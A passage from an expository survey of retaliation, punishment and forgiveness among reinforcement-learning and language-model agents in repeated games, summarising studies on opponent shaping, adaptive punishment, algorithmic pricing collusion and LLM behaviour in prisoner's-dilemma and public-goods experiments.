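DUOS trains its rule on many simulated lifetimes. The partner is a copy in 40 per cent of them, an ordinary learner in another 40 per cent, and an agent that nearly always cooperates or nearly always defects in the rest. Lee and colleagues then train opponents to exploit the rule and add them to the set of partners. DUOS ranked first on average across five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the coin game, and it also ranked first when paired with itself.

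Lee and colleagues note that agents can use opponent shaping to exploit others as well as to reach mutual cooperation, so a high score does not necessarily mean a fair outcome. One earlier method extorts ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma. B should therefore be wary of adapting freely to a partner that knows how B learns.

### Learning from public punishment

Agents can also learn from others' punishments. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2023), every agent sees all punishments, learns to predict what the group disapproves of, and receives a bonus for punishing in line with the group. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster and colleagues, 2022) found that even a pointless rule can help, because enforcing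 it gives agents practice.

A bonus gives agents a reason to punish, but they may start to punish just to earn the bonus. When Tang and colleagues tested a norm-based method with such a bonus in the coin game, both agents ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. Another method with a bonus for punishing did worse than ordinary independent learning in three other games.

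### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

Tang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), offers no bonus. It calculates each punishment from three components.

The detector is a network that learns which of a partner's possible actions would lower the agent's own reward most. It gives each action a probability, which is higher for more harmful actions. An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely, which is 20 per cent when there are five. Once trained, the detector stays fixed while the agent learns to play.

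The severity of the punishment is the action's probability divided by the highest probability of any action. In a test where players could contribute all, some or none of their money to a common pool, players who contributed nothing received the full punishment. Two partial contributions received 79 and 70 per cent of it, and a full contribution received none.

The probability that the agent punishes starts at 1 and falls if punishment does not work. The agent divides time into windows and counts punishment as having failed in a window if the partner did not defect less often than before. The probability is 1 minus the share of past windows in which punishment failed. If a partner defects at a constant rate, the probability drops to one half in the fourth window and one ninth in the eleventh.

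The detector measures harm, so it cannot distinguish A withholding a file from A's job crashing. It also compares actions only with one another, so if a partner has just two options and one is even slightly worse for the agent, an ideally trained detector would classify the worse one as a defection and assign it the full punishment.

### How large the penalty has to be

Tang and colleagues analyse a public goods game with five agents. Each has 1 point and decides whether to put it into a pool, which triples and then pays out equally to everyone. A contribution returns 3/5, or 0.6 points, to the agent that made it, so contributing loses that agent 0.4 points. If each of the other four agents takes f points from anyone who does not contribute, contributing is better when

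4f > 0.4, or f > 0.1.

This assumes that all four always punish with full severity. If each punishes with probability p, the penalty has to exceed 0.1/p. At the penalty of 0.7 that Tang and colleagues used in their main test of this game, defecting again becomes better than cooperating once p falls below one seventh. If a partner defects constantly, this happens in the tenth window, so the partner could wear the punishers down, much as retaliators did in Wolff's model.

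In the experiments, agents needed a larger penalty to cooperate fully than the calculated threshold of 0.1, at which learning should begin to favour contributing. With a penalty of 0.3 or more, they cooperated fully however much the punisher lost by punishing, up to 1.4 points, the highest value tested. With a penalty of 0.2, they cooperated fully only if the punisher lost at most 0.4 points. The punisher's loss can therefore disrupt learning even when the penalty is above the threshold.

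### Which components matter

Tang and colleagues tested APC in four more complex games, with five training runs in each:

- **Coin game:** as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment.
- **Snowdrift:** an agent that clears a pile of snow loses 4 points, and every agent gains 6.
- **Stag hunt:** agents can catch a hare alone for 1 point or hunt a stag together for a shared 10.
- **Foraging:** some agents can take forbidden berries worth 4 points, which permanently lowers the value of the berries other agents collect from 3 points to 1.

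They then replaced the trained detector with an untrained one and, in a separate test, fixed the probability of punishing at 1. The table shows the group's total reward from the game, excluding points lost by punishing or being punished.

| Game | Agents | Penalty and punisher's cost | Full method | Untrained detector | Punishing probability fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 | 1.1 | 24.628 | 0.010 | 24.617 |
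| Snowdrift | 4 | 2.1 | 119.618 | 31.804 | 119.458 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0.4 | 18.960 | 0.014 | 18.959 |
| Foraging | 12 | 0.7 | 439.283 | 60.645 | 438.760 |

Accurate detection was essential, because an agent with an untrained detector punishes more or less arbitrary actions, and its partners cannot learn to avoid punishment that is unrelated to what they did.

The adaptive probability hardly mattered when partners also used the method, because they soon learned to cooperate and there was little left to punish. It did matter against fixed programs that always defected, because APC gradually stopped wasting points on punishing them, while the version with a fixed probability kept punishing. Tang and colleagues did not test APC without graded severity, so the experiments do not show whether a full punishment for every defection would have worked as well.

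### Who pays when a formula punishes

In APC, agents learn how to play, but the formula determines whether they punish. Punishing others reduces an agent's own reward. In the public goods game, this reduction is the same whether or not the agent contributes, so it cancels out of the calculation above.

This solves the free-rider problem only if operators leave the formula switched on. One punisher's penalty of 0.7 points is enough to deter a defector that would gain 0.4, so each operator could switch off its own agent's punishment, save 0.7 points per defection and rely on the others. The saving is small while everyone cooperates, but it continues for as long as agents defect by accident. If each agent accidentally fails to contribute in 5 per cent of rounds, an agent that punishes the other four loses an average of 0.14 points a round by doing so.

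Agents might also learn to avoid losing points by punishing, without any change to the formula. In games where they see only part of the board, they can punish only partners in view, so they could avoid the loss by staying away from defectors. Tang and colleagues do not report such behavior.

Agents' reluctance to give up reward in order to punish is only part of the difficulty. RL Punish, one of the methods in the comparison, trained a separate network to choose whom to punish so as to maximise the group's total reward. It too failed to learn effective punishment in the coin game, although it had no incentive to leave punishment to others. Together with the result for the untrained detector, this suggests that recognising what to punish is at least as hard as getting agents to give up reward to punish it.

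### Q-learners and people in the prisoner's dilemma

Economists have mostly studied a simpler method, Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of the estimated long-run payoff of each action in each situation. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by choosing at random. In most studies, exploration fades to nearly zero during training.

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25, S = 12, and R = 32, 40 or 48. The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners in each setting, stopping when neither learner had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. The data on people came from their own laboratory experiments and earlier ones. The table shows how often each group cooperated.

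| δ | R = 32, algorithms / people | R = 40, algorithms / people | R = 48, algorithms / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0.4% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.90 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in every setting, though four of the twelve differences were not statistically significant. Algorithms that explored far more during training cooperated more than people when δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points. In several less favourable settings, extra exploration made the algorithms cooperate less.

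People and algorithms also punished differently. Where cooperation was common, between 83 and 95 per cent of people followed tit for tat or grim trigger. Algorithms learned some tit for tat but almost never grim trigger. They more often learned win-stay, lose-shift, which people did not use. This rule punishes a defection with one round of mutual defection. Under the condition given earlier, that is enough to deter defection at R = 40 if δ is at least two thirds and at R = 48 if δ is above 0.09, but it is never enough at R = 32.

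Many algorithms learned a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift. It cooperates only after both players have defected, so two agents that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When the reward for mutual cooperation (R) is 48 points, each averages 36.5 points a round. An agent that always defects could average 37.5 against this rule, while the agent following the rule would average 18.5.

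Agents can learn such a poor rule because of how their estimates change. While both defect, each agent's estimate of the value of defecting falls until cooperation looks better. If both switch at about the same time, they receive the reward for mutual cooperation and learn to cooperate after mutual defection. Exploration then fades before they discover they could do better by defecting.

The rules that algorithms learn depend heavily on whom they train with. When Kasberger and colleagues had groups of ten algorithms change partners after each game, win-shift, lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10 per cent unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Operators who want their agents to trade with strangers therefore cannot rely on results from fixed pairs.

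Errors during training also change what algorithms learn. In one check, Kasberger and colleagues kept the chance of exploring at 5 per cent or more in every round. Since exploration picks either action with equal probability, this reverses at least 2.5 per cent of intended moves. Win-shift, lose-shift became less common, while win-stay, lose-shift and unconditional cooperation became more common. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) cites a related finding that random fluctuations in learning can promote cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues leave open the effect of errors from outside the learning process, such as those B faces when a job crashes or a log is wrong.

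### Retaliation in pricing games

The best-known claim that algorithms learn to retaliate comes from Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They trained pairs of Q-learners to set prices for two competing firms, and the algorithms settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut its rival for one period, the rival cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned system of reward and punishment.

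Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. On average, prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one firm was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own price in 99 per cent of pairs. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98 per cent, after 4.7 periods on average. The cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. On average, the firm that made it gained 0.035 in the first period and then lost 0.208.

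This looks like a short punishment that deters defection, but further tests pointed to a different interpretation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the algorithms' learning and examined what the algorithms would do in other situations.

- **Raising the price:** When they forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival, the rival usually cut its price just as it did after an undercut.
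- **A better way to defect:** They calculated each algorithm's most profitable strategy against its partner, which may involve deviating for many periods. It raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average.
- **A partner that really punishes:** Against a program playing grim trigger, 77 per cent of the algorithms undercut within four periods and so lost cooperation permanently.
- **New partners:** When they paired algorithms from different training runs, the price premium shrank by 80 per cent.

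In 89 per cent of pairs, the two algorithms' rules led back to the same prices from every starting point. A return to high prices after a price cut therefore doesn't show that the algorithms recognised a defection. Even random rules returned to the earlier prices 70 per cent of the time, though they took longer. The algorithms could have learned real retaliation, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote working punishment rules in the same format. Instead, prices stayed high because the algorithms had stopped exploring before they found the profitable deviations.

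To check whether these algorithms had trained for long enough, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs until their strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had. The best deviation still raised profits by 10.4 per cent. The results cover only simple Q-learners in one market, and more advanced agents might learn to retaliate selectively.

The time horizon also affects whether a deviation seems profitable. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) applies a similar forced-deviation test to algorithms that maximise their average profit. An unpunished deviation that raises profit by 20 per cent in one period adds only 0.2 per cent to average profit over 100 periods, so such an algorithm has little incentive either to deviate or to avoid deviating.

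Other work supports the view that high prices do not require retaliation. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learners that had no memory of past moves and so could not respond to a defection. The learners still cooperated much of the time, in cycles, when the gains from cooperation were large enough.

Some algorithms learn a recognisable punishment. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) used a Q-learner that had learned a simple rule in training. The algorithm charges the monopoly price of 4 if both firms did so in the previous round, drops to the competitive price of 1 after a deviation, and returns to 4 once both have charged 1. Against a copy of itself, the punishment lasts one round, as it does with win-stay, lose-shift.

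The disagreement matters for regulators because it affects which remedies would work. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats learned collusion as a version of Abreu's penal codes and proposes to detect and dismantle the punishments that support it. This would do little where high prices do not depend on punishment. Separating algorithms that trained together might work better in such markets, but the effect may not last. When Calvano and colleagues gave their algorithms new partners and let them keep learning, profits above the competitive level fell from 85 to about 20 per cent of the maximum, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

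## How language model agents retaliate and forgive

Reinforcement learning agents learn to play a game from its payoffs. With a language model, an operator can skip that training by describing the game in words and asking for a move. Language models learn from text that includes a good deal about tit for tat and the prisoner's dilemma. Their response to a defection may therefore depend as much on what people have written about such games, and on the wording of the instructions, as on the payoffs.

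*Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2025) found that GPT-4, released in 2023, kept defecting after its partner defected once, as grim trigger does. If A and B both behaved this way, the first crashed job would end their exchange.

### Five models after one bad round

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in January 2026. They told each model what both players had done in the previous round and asked for its next move, rather than inferring its strategy from games. They did this 50 times for each possible outcome, labelled the two options L and R, and used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

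This method covers situations that seldom arise in play. When the same five models played one another for ten rounds, none defected before the last round, so there was no retaliation to study.

The table shows how often each model chose to cooperate. All five always cooperated after mutual cooperation. The last column is a calculation of how often two copies of a model would cooperate in the long run if they kept to these rates and chance reversed 5 per cent of their moves.

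| Model | After only its partner defected | After only it defected | After both defected | Closest rule | Cooperation with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim trigger | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | Win-stay, lose-shift | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | Firm But Fair | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Near 0% | 54% | Near 100% | Between the two rules above | 84% |
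| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit for tat | 86% |

Only Llama showed much leniency. The other four retaliated almost every time their partner alone had defected.

The models differed more in forgiveness. If the partner defects once, then cooperates while the model retaliates, the model is in the situation shown in the third column. Claude and Llama would then resume cooperation, and GPT-5 would do so about half the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro would almost always keep defecting, so on this evidence they are no more forgiving than GPT-4 was.

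Claude's rule, which Pal and colleagues call Forgiver, makes the same moves as Firm But Fair. After an error, two copies would alternate defections, as tit-for-tat agents do, but the next error by either agent would end the alternation. This is why the calculation gives 73 per cent for Claude and 50 per cent for tit for tat.

The more forgiving rules are also easier to exploit. A partner that always defects against Claude's rule alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point. It averages 3 points a round, the same as it would earn by cooperating, and does slightly better than that if earlier rounds count for more. GPT-5's rule has the same weakness. With a 1 per cent chance of the game ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's answers still formed an equilibrium.

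Llama seems to offer the best combination, since it recovers well from errors and still deters defection. But its leniency disappeared when Pal and colleagues replaced the prompt's statement that the interaction would last several rounds with a stated probability of ending after each round. Llama's answers then matched grim trigger, even at a probability of 1 per cent, where a game lasts 100 rounds on average.

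Claude gave the same answers whether the game had a 1 or a 50 per cent chance of ending after each round. GPT-5 adjusted more sensibly, cooperating less after mutual defection when the game was expected to be shorter. When the cost of cooperation was higher, GPT-4o and Gemini moved from win-stay, lose-shift towards the harsher grim trigger, and Gemini also defected in the first round.

The answers changed again when the prompt described the last two rounds. GPT-5 could cooperate after its partner had defected on it, provided that GPT-5 had defected on that partner the round before. A player using contrite tit for tat accepts retaliation in the same way. Claude became harsher in one case, defecting after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it the round before that. Claude would normally retaliate right after being exploited, which would prevent this sequence, so the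 change would matter mainly after an error.

### Strategies written as programs

A language model can also write a complete strategy in advance for a program to carry out. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested such strategies from four models in May 2026. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles, then turned them into code. The programs played 1,000-round matches, with and without a 10 per cent chance that each move would be reversed.

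The strategies that the models wrote to be cooperative were hard to exploit. In matches without errors, they and their aggressive opponents cooperated almost equally often, with a gap of about 0.1 percentage points, or one round in 1,000, for all four models. Tit for tat would have the same gap, because aggressive strategies exploit it only in the first round.

Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents in which the more successful attitudes spread until one took over. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 500 runs per condition with the most direct prompt. If all attitudes did equally well, the aggressive one would take over in 33 per cent of runs that start with equal numbers of each attitude and 67 per cent of runs that start with eight aggressive agents.

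| Model | Even start, no errors | Even start, errors | Aggressive majority, no errors | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Without errors, the other attitudes usually won even when they started in the minority, but errors removed most of this advantage. One would expect this if many of the cooperative programs resemble tit for tat.

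The evidence that newer models handle errors better is weak. In runs with an even start, errors cut the share won by Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies by about 6 percentage points, averaged over the three prompts. An earlier study using the same procedure found a drop of about 13 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference between the two models is not statistically significant.

A model's developer predicted the outcome better than its generation did, though even that pattern may not last. Zúñiga Bolívar cites an earlier donation-game experiment in which an OpenAI model was the least cooperative of three, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models here.

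### A staged betrayal

An experimenter can observe retaliation and then forgiveness by forcing one player to defect. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) did this in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, using a ten-round market game played by agents based on Gemini Pro. Two firms choose how much to produce, and each firm's output lowers the other's profit per unit. If each firm maximizes only its own profit, both produce 5 units. Both earn more if they each produce only 3.75, which the agents did by round 5.

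In round 6 the experimenters set the partner's output at 5.625, the most profitable reply to the agent's output of 3.75. The agent raised its output to 5. In round 7 they cut the partner's output to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75. The profits below follow from the game's formula.

| | Agent's output | Partner's output | Agent's profit | Partner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
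| Betrayal and retaliation | 5 | 5.625 | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| Conciliatory move | 3.75 | 2.5 | 32.8 | 21.9 |

The retaliation was mild, since the agent only went back to what it would have produced without cooperation. The partner's cut in output, which Yao and colleagues call an apology, is closer to reparation by action, because it raised the agent's profit by 4.7 points above the cooperative level and lowered the partner's by 6.2. The experiment does not show whether the partner could have restored cooperation with a smaller loss of profit by returning its output to 3.75, or by explaining itself in words.

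The timing is also unclear. The two firms are supposed to choose simultaneously, yet the paper places the betrayal and the agent's response in the same round. If the agent had still been producing 3.75 when its partner betrayed it, the partner would have earned 31.6 in that round.

The paper shows one such sequence and does not give the number of runs. It reports that other models with long context windows behave similarly, but gives no figures for them. The agent may also have retaliated because its prompt told it to. The paper prints its cooperative prompt for a different game, in which agents bid for a resource, and that prompt instructs the agent to punish exploitation by bidding high in the next round. If the market game used similar instructions, the retaliation shows that the model can follow a punishment schedule, and the return to cooperation is the more informative result.

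### Partners that never contribute

Some models hardly respond to defection. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) covers five recent models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers chose models that operators might plausibly use to run many agents at once.

Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a disaster may wipe out everything they have kept. In one part of the experiment, a single model played with five partners scripted to follow a fixed rule, with ten games for each combination of model, rule and level of risk.

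When its partners never contributed, the model could not save the group, because even giving all 40 of its units would leave the pool 80 short. Its best reply was to give nothing, which is also the simplest way to retaliate in this game. None of the five models did so consistently, and two kept contributing in games whose outcome was already settled.

In separate questions, several models correctly judged which of two plans had the higher expected payoff at different levels of risk, but their contributions barely changed. Misunderstanding the game therefore does not fully explain their behavior, and a model's explanation of how it would respond to a defector may be a poor predictor of what it does.

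The games differ too much for the sharp contrast with GPT-4 to show that models have become more forgiving. Withholding money from a pool hurts the whole group. A model may also keep giving because the instructions set a target and hint at an equal split. When Huynh and colleagues removed the moral language from the prompt, the models still contributed when there was no risk of disaster. Most gave less once the prompt also said that only their own payoff mattered.

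In groups that mixed two models, one partner that stopped contributing in the last round could make the group fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. The other agents could not retaliate because the game was over. Groups that had contributed more than necessary could still succeed despite the defection.

### Punishing members of a group

Costly punishment lets group members single out a defector, and having this option usually raises contributions among people. Teo's working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026) tested it on Qwen 2.5, a family of models that researchers can run on their own computers.

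Four agents play for ten rounds. Each gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each agent, so an agent that contributes all 20 ends the round 12 tokens worse off than if it had kept them. After seeing the contributions, an agent can give up 1 token to take 3 from another. Four such punishments cancel the gain from contributing nothing.

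The table covers models from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. A positive figure in the fourth column means agents received more punishment the more they contributed. The last column gives the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Punishment received per token contributed | Correlation between punishment received and given |
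|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

Punishment lowered final contributions by between 0.3 and 2.3 tokens at every model size, whereas it raised them by about 12 tokens in the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison. Three of the six models mainly punished generous players, which makes contributing even less attractive. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more than generous ones, and its contributions still fell slightly.

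Some people also punish generous players, often in revenge for punishment they received earlier. The low correlations suggest that the models were not taking revenge. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters already punished generous players more in round 1, before they had any punishment to avenge. The case against revenge is weaker for the 7-billion-parameter model, which punished low contributors more in round 1 but generous ones more over the whole game.

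However, the experiment is a poor test of revenge. Agents were told that punishment was anonymous, so a punished agent could not direct its response at the one responsible. The punishment prompt printed in the paper lists the current round's contributions but not any punishment the agent has received, so an agent may not have known there was anything to retaliate against.

These results also come from older, smaller models. Teo notes that the direction of punishment is not consistent across model sizes, so the results are weak evidence about the larger models of 2026. They do show that adding a punishment option to a group of agents can backfire if nobody checks whom the agents punish.

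### Whether agents adopt punishment themselves

The agents in Teo's experiment could punish from the start but had no rule for doing so. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) studied what rules agents would choose. Six agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, played one of three games. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two rules, and the group adopted those that won a majority vote. The researchers also used an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly revised a set of rules and kept those that scored well.

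None of the 30 groups that voted on their own rules proposed that agents give something up to punish one another. But 29 adopted an administrative penalty, such as a 5 per cent cut in the resources of an agent that contributed too little. The simulation did not enforce these penalties.

The evolutionary search produced two main rules for the public goods game. Agents should contribute all 10 tokens every round, and spend 1 token to punish a player that contributed less in the previous round. No agent should spend more than 1 token on punishment per round.

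This threat is large enough to outweigh the gain from defecting if everybody follows the rule. With six players, an agent that keeps its 10 tokens gains 7.5, because a contribution of 10 returns only 2.5 to the contributor. The other five can each take 3 tokens from it, for a total of 15. Three punishers would be enough, since together they would take 9.

The groups with evolved rules scored 0.47 on a measure that combines productivity, survival and lack of conflict, compared with 0.38 for groups that voted on their rules and 0.34 for groups without rules. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the difference to punishment. They argue that groups are reluctant to punish their own members, and that this reluctance doesn't affect an outside search for rules.

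The paper's appendix makes this less certain. It defines conflict in the public goods game as the share of tokens agents spent on punishment, and reports zero for every run, so the agents may never have punished anyone. The threat of punishment may have been enough, but the instruction to contribute everything could have produced the same result without the threat.

The comparison between voting and evolution is also uneven. Only the ten public goods groups had an action designed for punishment. Agents in the second game could attack or steal from one another, and those in the third could only trade. The evolutionary search used an evaluator instructed to assess whether the rules used punishment strategically, which steered the search towards punishment. Agents in the voting groups also risked elimination if they spent tokens on punishment, because the game removed the poorest player every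 ten rounds.

The evolved rules worked badly when the game changed. Niranjani and colleagues lowered the return on contributions until each token in the pot produced only 0.75 tokens for the whole group. The evolved rules still required agents to contribute everything and punish those that did not. They scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for groups that wrote their own rules. A schedule that one operator copies from another market could fail in the same way, because the agents would keep punishing conduct that is reasonable in the new market.

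### A punishment plan without forgiveness

Language models can also write extremely harsh plans. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) built a system that plans uncooperative behavior for one agent in a group of four that shares a resource, such as a stock of fish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plans in advance, and the system could adjust them after each turn.

In the sample plan for punishment, the agent takes 6 to 8 units a turn for six turns and repeatedly warns the others not to take more than 8. In turn 7, another agent takes 15. The first agent then takes 40 units in every remaining turn and announces "No forgiveness - continuing as warned."

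This is grim trigger with a public warning. The trigger and the size of the response are clear, but there is no way to return to cooperation. The response is also poorly targeted, because emptying the stock harms the two agents that kept to the limit as much as the one that broke it. The plan's projected gain is 282 units, although according to another plan in the paper, a much lower rate of 25 units a turn would exhaust the stock by turn 7.

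Even stranger, the plan names the offender and the turn of the offence before the game begins. An agent that followed it literally would retaliate on schedule, whether or not anyone had broken the limit.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues classed punishment as an uncooperative behavior and asked Claude to simulate it, so the plan is not evidence of how Claude behaves when a partner defects. Of the six behaviors they tested, punishment did the least harm to the shared stock, because it normally begins only after a violation. The example shows that an operator who asks a model for a deterrent should specify how the punishment ends.

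### How much the wording matters

Whether a model appears to forgive may depend on how the experimenter presents the prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They told it that it was a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, and formatted this description as plain prose, a list or a table. With 30 runs per condition, the layout alone changed the model's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change moved another model's rate by only 1 point.

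Ye and colleagues measured overall cooperation, not retaliation, but an effect of this size could easily hide the difference between a forgiving model and an unforgiving one. The effect also matters when interpreting sample sizes. Pal and colleagues asked each question 50 times with settings that make a model's answers fairly predictable. Fifty answers to one prompt show how consistently a model responds to that prompt, but little about how it would respond to another.

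Telling agents to maximise their own points can stop them from forgiving. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected almost every time, though GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated under some conditions. The models in CoopEval were also told to maximise their own points, and they mostly defected when no mechanism supported cooperation. Operators are likely to give their agents such instructions, so experiments with neutral wording may overstate how forgiving agents in a real market would be.

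Huynh and colleagues report that outcomes in experiments with FAIRGAME, a testing framework, varied with the model, its assigned personality and the language of the prompt. The format of an agent's memory may also affect outcomes, and Ye and colleagues include it among the choices that researchers should vary before drawing conclusions. An operator who changes how an agent stores its history may unintentionally change its schedule of retaliation and forgiveness.

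### Familiar games and missing errors

A model may also recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs, even when neutral labels such as L and R hide the game's name, because the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 appear throughout the literature. In one of Zúñiga Bolívar's prompt styles, the models wrote strategies for a realistic scenario, such as a trade negotiation, described without game theory terms. The table compares the results with those from the direct prompt, in runs that started with an aggressive majority and had no errors.

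| Model | Aggressive wins, direct prompt | Aggressive wins, disguised game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% |

Aggressive strategies did much better with all four models when the game was disguised, plausibly because a model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma can reproduce well-known rules such as tit for tat, but has to work out its own response to an unfamiliar trade dispute. The model also had to translate the disguised strategies back into the original game, and this extra step may have weakened some of them.

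Most of the games are short. If two agents each err in 5 per cent of their moves, a ten-round game contains one accident on average, which leaves few rounds in which to observe retaliation, a return to cooperation and the response to a second offence.

If agents know when a short game will end, a late defection may be a response to the approaching end rather than to anything the partner did. The agent in Yao and colleagues' market game began to raise its output in round 9, and GPT-5 defected in the last round of Pal and colleagues' games when it knew the game would last exactly ten rounds.

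Retaliation is difficult because what looks like a defection may be an accident, and few tests include this problem. Of the experiments described here, only Zúñiga Bolívar's adds random errors, and there the models had already turned their strategies into code. Only the informal games in *Teaching AI Agents to Play Nice* let models respond to accidents as they happened. The other experiments show how models respond to a defection they can see clearly, whereas B can see that the file is missing but not why.

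None of these experiments lets a defector return under a new name. A useful test would pair a model with a partner that defects and disappears, then with a newcomer that plays similarly. The model might cooperate with the newcomer at once, which would encourage whitewashing, or make it earn cooperation first. Experimenters could repeat the test with an honest newcomer to measure how often the model punishes an innocent agent for another's defection.
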